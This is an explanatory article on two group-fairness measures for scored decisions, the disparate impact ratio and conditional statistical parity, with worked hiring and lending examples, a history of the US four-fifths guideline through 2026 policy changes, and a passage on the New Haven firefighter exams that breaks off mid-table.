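# The disparate impact ratio and conditional statistical parity: two tests of group fairness for scores

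## Scores, selection rates and the two criteria

The disparate impact ratio and conditional statistical parity are two criteria from group fairness research, which compares how a decision procedure treats groups of people, such as men and women. Both apply when an organisation scores people and acts on the scores, as when an employer ranks applicants with a test, a bank estimates the risk that a borrower will default, or a court estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Groups often score differently, so one group is hired, given loans or jailed at a higher rate than another. The disparate impact ratio divides one group's rate by the other's. Conditional statistical parity compares the rates only among people who are alike in respects that count as a legitimate reason for a difference, such as qualifications or criminal record. Simple arithmetic shows that the same set of decisions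 can satisfy either criterion while violating the other.

### From a score to a selection rate

A score is a number that a test or a model gives to each person. The decision-maker usually turns it into a decision with a cut-off: everyone at or above the cut-off gets the decision, and everyone below it does not. Write $S$ for the score, $t$ for the cut-off, $G$ for a person's group and $D$ for the decision, with $D = 1$ if $S \geq t$ and $D = 0$ otherwise. The selection rate of group $g$ is the share of its members who get the decision:

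$$r_g = P(D = 1 \mid G = g).$$

*Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, a survey of fairness criteria by Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), uses an invented set of twelve job applicants. The five women score 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The seven men score 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. An employer with a cut-off of 0.5 hires two women and four men, so the selection rates are 40% for women and 57% for men.

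A group's score base rate is the share of its members who score at or above a given cut-off. It depends on the cut-off. At 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same applicants have score base rates of 60% and 71%. As long as the employer applies one cut-off to everybody, the score base rate at that cut-off equals the selection rate. The two differ once someone adjusts the decisions for fairness. If the employer lowers the cut-off to 0.3 for women only, the women's selection rate rises to 60%, while their score base rate at 0.5 stays at 40%.

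Some decisions do not use a cut-off, so *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision rule more generally, as a function $d$ that gives a person with visible attributes $x$ a probability $d(x)$ of receiving the decision. With a cut-off, $d(x)$ is always 0 or 1, and with a lottery it is the same for everyone. A group's selection rate is the average of $d(x)$ over its members.

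### Parity, gap and ratio

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, means that all groups have the same selection rate. For two groups $a$ and $b$:

$$r_a = r_b.$$

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) points out that under exact parity, learning that a person was selected gives an observer no information about the person's group. The paper's formal definition of parity allows a tolerance, which for a yes-or-no decision is a limit on the absolute difference between the two selection rates.

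That difference is the parity gap, $r_a - r_b$. The disparate impact ratio takes the same two numbers and divides them:

$$\mathrm{DI} = \frac{r_b}{r_a}.$$

Parity corresponds to a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1. In the twelve-person example, the gap is 17 percentage points and the ratio is 0.70. Researchers often report both, as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does under the names "statistical parity difference" and "disparate impact ratio". By convention, a ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny, a four-fifths threshold that comes from a US federal guideline on hiring. In *The Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) treat the ratio as a relaxed form of statistical parity that allows a slack of 0.2.

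The name comes from the same legal setting, in which disparate impact means that a procedure looks neutral but has widely different results for different groups. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, introduced the ratio to computer science as a formal definition and an algorithmic problem, though they credit Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini with earlier work on the "80% rule" as one of a larger family of measures. They divide by the majority group's selection rate. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) divides instead by the rate of the most selected group and uses the shorter name "impact ratio". The ratio can exceed 1 under the first definition but not under the second.

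The same gap between selection rates gives a different ratio depending on how high the rates are. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by one point, as do rates of 52% and 51%, but the ratios are 0.50 and 0.98. The ratio also depends on which decision is counted. If an employer hires 90% of one group and 80% of another, the hiring ratio is 0.89, well above the threshold, but the second group's rejection rate is twice the first's. When the decision is unwelcome, a ratio above 1 indicates a disadvantage for the group whose rate is in the numerator. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which evaluates models that predict loan default, interprets its lending ratios this way.

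The lending results also show that a good ratio can reveal little about the rates behind it. A method that adjusts a finished model's decisions improved the ratio for partnerships relative to corporations from 0.653 to 1.042, close to parity. But the predicted default rate for every type of business also rose, from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, although only 5% of the businesses in the data defaulted.

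The ratio also doesn't reflect the number of people it is calculated from. If the employer in the small example hired one more woman, the ratio would rise from 0.70 to 1.05. Feldman and colleagues note that their definition leaves out statistical significance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* finds adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference in rates is statistically significant.

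### Two kinds of base rate

Much confusion in this field comes from the phrase "base rate". The score base rate describes what the test or model produced. The outcome base rate describes the people: it is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is in fact true, such as the share of borrowers who repay. With $Y = 1$ for a person who has the outcome, it is

$$p_g = P(Y = 1 \mid G = g).$$

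Among the twelve applicants, the label $Y$ is 1 for three of the five women and five of the seven men, so the outcome base rates are 60% and 71%. The score base rates at the cut-off of 0.5 are 40% and 57%. The reliability of an outcome base rate depends on how the outcome was recorded. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that a hiring label records somebody's earlier judgement, possibly a prejudiced one, whereas a college can eventually observe whether a student graduates with high grades.

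The two base rates have a firm connection when the score is calibrated. A calibrated score is one for which, in every group, people with the value $s$ have the outcome at rate $s$: of the borrowers with a score of 0.8, 80% repay, whether they are men or women. A group's average score then equals its outcome base rate. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove it by counting. Take everyone in the group with a given score. The sum of their scores is the score times their number, and by calibration this is also how many of them have the outcome. Adding up over all the scores, the group's total score equals its total number of people with the outcome, and dividing by the size of the group gives the result. In symbols:

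$$E[S \mid G = g] = \sum_s s\,P(S = s \mid G = g) = \sum_s P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, G = g)\,P(S = s \mid G = g) = p_g.$$

Suppose a bank scores 100 people in one group, 50 at 0.8 and 50 at 0.2. If the score is calibrated, 40 of those at 0.8 and 10 of those at 0.2 repay, so the outcome base rate is 50% and the average score is 0.5. In another group of 100, 20 people score 0.8 and 80 score 0.2. Sixteen people at each score repay, so the outcome base rate is 32% and the average score is 0.32. A cut-off of 0.5 selects 50 people from the first group and 20 from the second. The ratio of the outcome base rates is 0.64, but the ratio of the selection rates is 0.40. With a calibrated score, the groups' average scores differ by exactly as much as their outcome base rates. How the cut-off changes that difference depends on how each group's scores are distributed around it.

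A calibrated score cannot give equal selection rates at every cut-off when outcome base rates differ. Equal rates at every cut-off would mean that the groups had the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same average score and the same outcome base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. Parity can still occur at a single cut-off. If 50 people in the second group scored 0.6 and 50 scored 0.1, only 35 would repay, but a cut-off of 0.5 would select half of each group. A cut-off of 0.7 would select half of the first group and nobody from the second.

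Corbett-Davies and colleagues use "calibration" for a weaker condition, under which people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group, whatever that rate is. COMPAS, a risk score from 1 to 10 that US courts use, could meet this condition, but a group's average score would not be its base rate. Some authors define parity for the score itself rather than for a decision. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, require equal average predictions across groups and add that decisions will then be equal if all groups face the same decision function. This does not follow when the decision function is a cut-off. A group with half its members at 0.8 and half at 0.2 has the same average as a group with everyone at 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.6 selects half of the first group and none of the second.

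### Comparing like with like

Conditional statistical parity begins with a choice of legitimate factors, the attributes that may explain a difference in selection rates. People who share the same value of those factors form a stratum. The criterion requires equal selection rates across groups within every stratum. With $L$ for the legitimate factors:

$$P(D = 1 \mid L = \ell, G = a) = P(D = 1 \mid L = \ell, G = b) \quad \text{for every } \ell.$$

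In Corbett-Davies and colleagues' example, courts satisfy conditional statistical parity if they detain Black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at equal rates.

The idea behind conditional statistical parity predates the name. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders argued that existing methods, which aimed for equal overall acceptance rates, caused reverse discrimination whenever part of the difference in rates had an acceptable explanation. Kamiran and colleagues extended the work in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013), whose main example is a job for which a larger share of male than female applicants are highly educated. Carey and Wu date the criterion to this later paper, although the 2011 conference paper already contains it. Corbett-Davies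 and colleagues then wrote the formula for "conditional statistical parity" that later work commonly cites.

Decisions violate conditional statistical parity if selection rates differ between groups in even one stratum. Makhlouf and colleagues stratify twelve job applicants by education and job experience. Two women and two men have education level 8 and experience 2, and the employer hires one of the women and both men. One woman and one man have education level 12 and experience 8, and the employer hires both. The rates are equal in the second stratum but not in the first, so the decisions violate the criterion. Four of the twelve applicants have a combination of education and experience that nobody of the other sex shares, so their selection rates can't be compared with the other sex's. This happens more often when the strata are finer.

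Everything therefore turns on what goes into $L$. If it is empty, there is a single stratum containing everybody, and the criterion reduces to statistical parity. At the other extreme, if $L$ holds every attribute that the decision rule uses and the rule ignores group membership, the criterion holds automatically. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, call it vacuous where the factors include stand-ins for the group, as a postcode is for race in a segregated city. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field, and accept that there is no objective answer. They think working hours a reasonable explanation for a difference in pay between men and women, and being a husband or a wife a poor one, because it is so close to gender itself. Carey and Wu, illustrating the same criterion with a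 prediction of income, offer relationship status as a possible legitimate factor. (The outcome $Y$ can also serve as the conditioning variable, which produces a different family of criteria.)

### Parity within strata and a ratio of 0.73

In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and treats one qualification as the only legitimate factor. Of these applicants, 600 in group A and 300 in group B have the qualification. The employer selects 60% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones, without regard to group.

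| | Group A: applicants | Group A: selected | Group B: applicants | Group B: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 600 | 360 (60%) | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| Unqualified | 400 | 80 (20%) | 700 | 140 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 1,000 | 320 (32%) |

Conditional statistical parity holds exactly. The overall selection rates are 44% and 32%, so the parity gap is 12 points and the disparate impact ratio is 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.73, below the four-fifths threshold.

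The whole gap is a composition effect, arising because the groups are spread differently over the two strata. If a share $w$ of a group has the qualification, this employer selects $0.6w + 0.2(1 - w) = 0.2 + 0.4w$ of the group. The groups' shares differ by 0.3, and $0.4 \times 0.3$ gives the 12 points. If the selection rates within each stratum stayed the same, group B would need 380 qualified applicants instead of 300 for the ratio to reach 0.8. Žliobaitė and colleagues give a similar example in which 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university. The university admits men and women at the same rate within each programme, but most of the women apply to the more competitive one, so it admits 36% of the men and 24% of the women, a ratio of 0.67.

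Whether the 0.73 is a false alarm depends on whether the job needs the qualification. If it does, the ratio reflects a difference that the employer did not create. If it doesn't, the requirement itself keeps group B out, and conditioning on the qualification hides the problem. As Feldman and colleagues recount, the doctrine of disparate impact began with such a case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court made a company stop selecting workers by high school diplomas and intelligence tests, which were strongly correlated with race.

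### A ratio of 1 and worse treatment in every stratum

Now suppose group B is better qualified, with 700 qualified applicants to group A's 500, and the employer holds group B to a harsher standard.

| | Group A: applicants | Group A: selected | Group B: applicants | Group B: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 300 (60%) | 700 | 350 (50%) |
| Unqualified | 500 | 100 (20%) | 300 | 50 (17%) |
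| All | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |

Statistical parity holds, with a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1. Yet among both the qualified and the unqualified, members of group B are less likely to get the job than members of group A. If the employer had applied group A's rates to group B, 420 qualified and 60 unqualified people would have got the job. That total of 480 is 80 more than group B received under the harsher standard. Group B's better qualifications exactly offset this loss, so the two groups' overall selection rates are equal.

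Within each stratum, group B's selection rate is five sixths of group A's, or about 0.83. The disparate impact ratio is therefore above 0.8 for both the qualified and the unqualified, and someone who computed it separately for each might not pursue the case. Conditional statistical parity fails in both strata because, as defined, it requires exactly equal rates.

The employer could also keep the overall ratio at 1 much more crudely, by filling group B's 400 places with all 300 of its unqualified applicants and only 100 of its 700 qualified ones. Dwork and colleagues describe this as a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a decision-maker picks unsuitable members of a group and their poor results then serve to justify later discrimination. Conditioning on the qualification would expose it here. Makhlouf and colleagues caution, however, that an employer can use a similar tactic under conditional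 parity. Within a stratum, it could choose carefully from one group and carelessly from the other.

### Neither criterion implies the other

The employer in the first example satisfies conditional statistical parity but violates statistical parity, and the employer in the second does the reverse, so neither criterion implies the other. Ritov and colleagues also call the two criteria "generally incomparable", though they consider disparities that cancel out on average to be rare in practice. An auditor who has only the overall ratio still cannot rule out such disparities.

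If both groups are spread over the strata in the same proportions, equal selection rates within each stratum imply equal rates overall. Even then, equal overall rates don't imply equal rates within each stratum. Suppose each group has 500 qualified and 500 unqualified applicants. An employer who selects 60% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified applicants in group A, and 50% and 30% in group B, selects 40% of each group overall.

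When the proportions differ, as they usually do, satisfying both criteria exactly becomes very restrictive. Suppose there are two strata and conditional parity holds, with selection rates $q$ for the qualified and $u$ for the unqualified in both groups. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the shares of each group with the qualification, the parity gap is

$$r_a - r_b = (w_a - w_b)(q - u).$$

The gap is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or the qualification makes no difference to the decision. An employer who gives any weight to a qualification that one group holds more often cannot have exact parity both overall and within the strata. The four-fifths threshold allows a moderate gap. In the first example, 380 qualified applicants in group B would have been enough to bring the ratio to 0.8 while keeping conditional parity.

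## The US federal four-fifths guideline, 1978 to 2026

The four-fifths threshold comes from rules on hiring and promotion that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate. Computer scientists later built it into a formal definition of disparate impact. Since 2025, the federal government has been working to abolish the rules that contain it.

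### From *Griggs* to the Uniform Guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also permits professionally developed ability tests, as long as the employer does not design, intend or use them to discriminate. According to the introduction to the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), some employers read this as permission to use any professional test, even one that excluded minority applicants, provided they did not intend the exclusion. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, took the opposite view in its 1966 guidelines. It held that the employer's intent was irrelevant and that a test screening out a higher proportion of minority applicants had to fairly measure or predict job performance.

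The Supreme Court agreed in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), a case about diploma and intelligence test requirements at a North Carolina power plant. The Court cited census figures showing that 12% of Black men in the state had finished high school, compared with 34% of white men, a ratio of 0.35. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Court ruled against the company because neither requirement had been shown to relate to job performance. It held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" and that an employer may keep such a practice only if it is a business necessity. The Court did not specify how large a disparity must be before an employer has to justify the practice.

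By the end of 1976, disagreements between the EEOC and other agencies had produced two competing sets of guidelines. The Carter administration pressed for a single set, which the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted in August 1978. A panel advising California's Fair Employment Practice Commission had already put the 80% figure into state guidelines in 1972.

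### What section 4D provides

Section 4D of the guidelines, now part of the EEOC's regulations (2024 edition), sets the threshold. The enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for disparate impact. They generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths as evidence of it.

Both halves of the rule have exceptions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged members of a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at the procedure's results over a longer period, or at its results in similar circumstances elsewhere. The previous section's example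 of twelve applicants is an obvious candidate for this treatment, because one more hire moved the ratio from 0.70 to 1.05.

Another exception covers employers whose special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female applicants unusual. Suppose an employer hires 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.90. A recruiting campaign then attracts 100 more applicants from group B, of whom the employer hires 20. Group B now has 65 jobs instead of 45, but its selection rate falls to 32.5% and the ratio to 0.65. Discouraging applicants has the opposite effect. If only the 20 strongest candidates in group B apply and the employer hires 10 of them, the ratio is 1.

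The agencies explained the calculation in *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). In their example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other rates by the white rate gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians. The agencies expected employers to compare men with women, and each racial or ethnic group with the group that had the highest selection rate, but not to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. They thought that a neutral procedure without adverse impact by race or sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup.

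Selection rates can be equal by race and by sex but differ between subgroups defined by both. Suppose four subgroups are of equal size, and an employer selects 50% of Black men and white women but 30% of white men and Black women. Men, women, Black applicants and white applicants all have a selection rate of 40%, so every ratio that the agencies asked for is 1, but the ratio of the lower subgroup rate to the higher one is 0.60.

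### From a low ratio to liability

A ratio below 0.8 does not by itself make a procedure unlawful. The agencies wrote in 1978 that the rule was a "practical device" for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies and not a legal definition of discrimination. An employer with a low ratio could change the procedure or justify it, normally through validation, which means collecting evidence that the procedure is related to the job. An employer might show that test scores correlate with later performance, or that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist.

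The evidence also had to support the way the employer used the scores. Ranking applicants from the top down needed stronger evidence than using a pass mark that only screened out the unqualified, because ranking is likely to exclude more people from lower-scoring groups. The employer still had to justify the pass mark if it had an adverse impact.

Validation thus plays a similar role to the choice of legitimate factors in conditional statistical parity. Under the guidelines, the employer in the previous section, whose ratio was 0.73, would have to show that the job required the qualification.

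Congress wrote a version of this procedure into Title VII in 1991, without mentioning the four-fifths guideline. The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". An employer who succeeds can still lose if the plaintiff identifies an alternative practice with less impact and the employer refuses to adopt it.

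Under the "bottom line" policy in section 4C of the guidelines, the agencies usually took no action over individual steps of a hiring process if the process as a whole showed no adverse impact. An employer could therefore keep a test that was irrelevant to the job and compensate by hiring enough of the minority applicants who passed it. The agencies defended this policy as a sensible use of limited resources and left the legal question to the courts.

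In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a written test for promotion to supervisor. 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates had passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white ones. The Court held that this favourable overall result was not a defence against claims by the Black candidates who had failed the test.

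### The arithmetic of a ratio

Because the threshold is a ratio, the parity gap it allows depends on the highest selection rate. If that rate is $r_{\max}$, another group with rate $r$ meets the threshold when

$$r_{\max} - r \leq 0.2\,r_{\max}.$$

This permits a gap of 2 percentage points when the top rate is 10% and a gap of 18 points when it is 90%. A gap of ten points can pass or fail:

| Selection rates | Gap | Ratio of selection rates | Rejection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
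|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 10 points | 0.50 | 80% and 90% | 1.13 |
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 0.83 | 40% and 50% | 1.25 |
| 95% and 90% | 5 points | 0.95 | 5% and 10% | 2.00 |

Both measures are useful. The gap gives the number of people affected. In a group of 1,000 applicants, a gap of ten points is 100 jobs, whether the rates are 60% and 50% or 20% and 10%. The ratio gives an applicant's relative chances. At 20% and 10%, applicants in the group with the lower rate have half the chance of those in the other group, but at 60% and 50% their chance is only a sixth lower.

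The ratio also has a weakness when selection rates are high. If every group's rate is at least 80%, no group can fall below the threshold. For example, an employer that laid off a fifth of one group and nobody in the other would have a retention ratio of exactly 0.8, which meets the threshold.

The last row of the table shows a milder form of the same problem, which also arose with the earlier rates of 90% and 80%: one rejection rate is twice the other. For a group exactly at the threshold, the rejection rate divided by that of the most selected group is

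$$\frac{1 - 0.8\,r_{\max}}{1 - r_{\max}} = 1 + \frac{0.2\,r_{\max}}{1 - r_{\max}}.$$

A group selected at exactly four fifths of the top rate is rejected 1.02 times as often as the top group when the top selection rate is 10%, 1.2 times as often when it is 50% and 2.8 times as often when it is 90%. A four-fifths test on rejections would flag any group whose rejection rate was more than 1.25 times the lowest. It would be stricter than the test on selections when the top selection rate was above five ninths (about 56%) and more lenient below that. For example, selection rates of 20% and 10% fail the test on selections but pass the one on rejections, while rates of 95% and 90% do the reverse.

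The guidelines compare selection rates, which makes sense for most hiring. An employer with few places rejects nearly everyone in every group, so the rejection rates are bound to be similar. In a background check that most people pass, the selection rates are bound to be similar, so an auditor learns more from the rejection rates. Comparing rates of the rarer outcome is reasonable, although it means switching measures when the rates cross 50%.

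The parity gap avoids the choice between counting selections and counting rejections, since its size is the same for both. The odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of selection by the other's, also avoids it. For selection rates of 95% and 90%, the odds are 19 to 1 and 9 to 1, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.47. Counting rejections instead gives the reciprocal, 2.11, which represents the same strength of disparity. However, fewer employers would understand an odds ratio.

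### A rule of thumb becomes a definition

Feldman and colleagues brought the four-fifths threshold into computer science, defining a data set as having disparate impact if the ratio was 0.8 or less. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that this substituted one part of a legal procedure for the whole. "Disparate impact" can refer to a body of law, a finding by a court or regulator, or the metric. In their view, researchers too readily assume that computing the metric establishes the finding.

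A plaintiff in court must choose a population for comparison, whereas the disparate impact ratio uses whoever is in the data set. For example, a plaintiff who claims that a fire department discriminates against women in Brooklyn must decide whether to compare its firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. The plaintiff also needs a suitable statistical test and a causal link between the disparity and the employer's practice. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and an employer can still defend a statistically significant disparity as a business necessity.

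Watkins and colleagues also show that the definition departs from the regulation it generalises, because it divides by the majority's selection rate instead of the highest one. Suppose an employer selects 50% of the majority, 70% of one minority and 50% of another. The last group has a ratio of 1 under the definition and 0.71 under section 4D. The definition also replaces "selection" with a "positive" outcome in any setting. A ratio of exactly 0.80 indicates adverse impact under the definition, but it did not for the Hispanic applicants in the agencies' 1979 example.

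The threshold passed from research papers into software. The fairness check in fairmodels, a package for the programming language R, compares groups on five measures, including accuracy and the false positive rate. By default it applies the same limits to all five, accepting any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The guidelines don't support this, because section 4D concerns only selection rates. The shared limits can also produce odd results. A model that is right about 90% of one group and 75% of another has an accuracy ratio of 0.83 and passes, although its error rate is two and a half times as high for the second group. A model with false positive rates of 1% for one group and 2% for the other fails, although the rates differ by only one percentage point.

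The rule can still serve as a first screen. An employer needs only the numbers of applicants and hires in each group to apply it, and anyone can check the result. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004), an analysis from personnel research, credits the rule with intuitive appeal and "arithmetic directness", but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use. The agencies wanted a simple rule, and in 1979 they said they would normally use the 80% rule without calculating statistical significance, except where an employer made large numbers of selections.

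Watkins and colleagues go too far when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. They deliberately leave aside how regulators use the rule, and courts have considered it too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, the Supreme Court cited the 80% standard in concluding that the city faced a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require a defence. Their criticism is much stronger against a toolkit that reports a pass or a fail. A crude screen does limited harm if somebody then examines sample sizes, the applicant pool and the needs of the job, but software that stops at the ratio leaves out that step.

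### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability, including under Title VII, and required a review of pending cases. It also directed the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate impact liability. The order could not repeal Title VII, but it changed how the government would enforce it. Two years earlier, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) had advised employers on how to assess the adverse impact of selection tools that use AI.

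The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further on 9 June 2026. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), it concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so an employer who may be liable for the disparity alone has a reason to make decisions with race in mind. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office reasons that it also forbids the government to push employers into doing so. As an example, the Office cites New Haven, which discarded the results of a firefighters' exam because white candidates had done better.

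The Office would keep disparate impact only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that has less impact and works equally well, taking cost into account. The Office considers the guidelines' validation rules far too demanding by this standard. It counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items employers must document, depending on the type of study. It also objects that employers often can't know whether they have an adverse impact until they look for one, which brings race into the evaluation of almost every practice.

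The guidelines support some of this. The bottom-line policy did allow an employer to keep an irrelevant test and balance its effects by hiring more minority applicants, as the agencies acknowledged. But the 1991 Act closed the most direct way to improve a ratio by forbidding employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. An employer with a low ratio can still validate its test, or look for another that predicts performance as well and excludes fewer people. Neither requires a quota, though the Office would answer that validation is so expensive that employers will prefer to adjust their numbers.

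*Griggs* is harder for the Office to accommodate. The Office lists high school graduation requirements among the practices that are presumptively job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down such a requirement in that case in 1971. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. This account is plausible, but the Court did not base its decision on it. The justices accepted that there was no discriminatory intent and said that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

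The text of the 1991 Act also supports the older reading. Congress passed it partly to undo *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), in which the Supreme Court had made disparate impact cases harder to win. One of the Act's stated purposes was to codify "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court had understood them in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. That purpose is hard to reconcile with reading "necessity" to mean "helpful". The Office relies on *Wards Cove* itself for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective, although Congress tied the concept of an alternative practice to the law as it stood the day before that decision. This last objection is not conclusive, because the Court in *Wards Cove* was quoting a 1988 opinion that four justices had joined.

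Disparate impact claims also have a practical use, because people rarely announce that they are discriminating, and a requirement can exclude a group without anyone intending it. When the Supreme Court allowed these claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it said they help plaintiffs counteract unconscious prejudice and disguised hostility. The Office cites the same decision for its warnings about quotas. If plaintiffs have to show that discrimination was probably intentional, disparate impact will cover few cases that the ban on intentional discrimination does not already cover.

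### What remains in force

Federal agencies have been acting on the opinion. The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July 2026, the National Law Review reported. At the end of July, the Office of Personnel Management removed the Uniform Guidelines from the rules on hiring for federal jobs but kept the requirement that selection procedures be job related. In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

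In October, the EEOC also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC had not issued a final rule by early December 2026, so section 4D was still in effect, although the agency responsible for it no longer wanted to enforce it.

Rescinding the guidelines would remove the 0.8 figure from federal employment guidance, but the three-step procedure is part of Title VII, and only Congress can repeal it. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, where workers can still bring their own claims. Judges would have to decide without the guidelines how large a disparity must be to show disparate impact, as they often do already using significance tests.

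Several states have their own laws. California's employment regulations cover adverse impact from automated decision systems. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, and the audits must report impact ratios.

The Supreme Court may soon change the federal law. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a dispute over admission to four selective middle schools in Maryland. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that a group of parents says the district designed a race-neutral policy to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans were not underrepresented among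 those admitted relative to their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether plaintiffs who allege intentional discrimination through a neutral policy must show a disparate impact of this kind.

The lower courts' test is a selection ratio in another form. If a group makes up a share $a$ of the applicants and a share $s$ of those admitted, then

$$\frac{s}{a} = \frac{r_g}{r},$$

where $r_g$ is the group's selection rate and $r$ is the rate for all applicants together. The courts therefore asked whether this ratio was below 1, using the average applicant for comparison where section 4D uses the most selected group.

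A group can lose many places under a policy that still passes that test. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants are Asian American and the schools have 200 places. If a new policy cuts the number of Asian Americans admitted from 100 to 66, they still get 33% of the places with 30% of the applications. Somin (2026) argues in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* that the lower courts' approach would permit deliberate discrimination against any group that remained well represented. Somin's wife represented the plaintiffs in the similar Virginia case on which the lower courts relied.

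The Court's ruling in the Maryland parents' case could also affect how disparate impact works under Title VII, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. The parents are not suing under that law, and the Court could decide their case without mentioning employment.

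## The New Haven firefighter exams: how the ratio moves with the cut-off

In late 2003, 118 New Haven firefighters took the exams for promotion to captain or lieutenant whose results the city later discarded, leading to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Supreme Court's opinion gives the number of people in each group who passed and the number who ranked high enough to compete for a vacancy, so it allows a comparison of the disparate impact ratio at two cut-offs on the same scores. (Feldman and colleagues later used the exam results to test a method of repairing data.)

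### Two cut-offs on the same exam

Each exam had a written part, with 100 multiple-choice questions on job knowledge, and an oral part, in which candidates told a panel of three assessors how they would handle hypothetical situations. The written part counted for 60% of the total score and the oral part for 40%. The pass mark was 70.

Passing did not guarantee promotion. Under the city's "rule of three", each vacancy had to go to one of the three highest scorers left on the list. With eight vacancies for lieutenant, only the top ten candidates could be promoted, and with seven vacancies for captain, only the top nine. The vacancies therefore created a second cut-off, higher than the pass mark.

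| Exam and group | Candidates | Passed | Ratio to white rate | In contention for a vacancy | Ratio to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain: white | 25 | 16 (64%) | | 7 (28%) | |
| Captain: Black | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Captain: Hispanic | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 0.59 | 2 (25%) | 0.89 |
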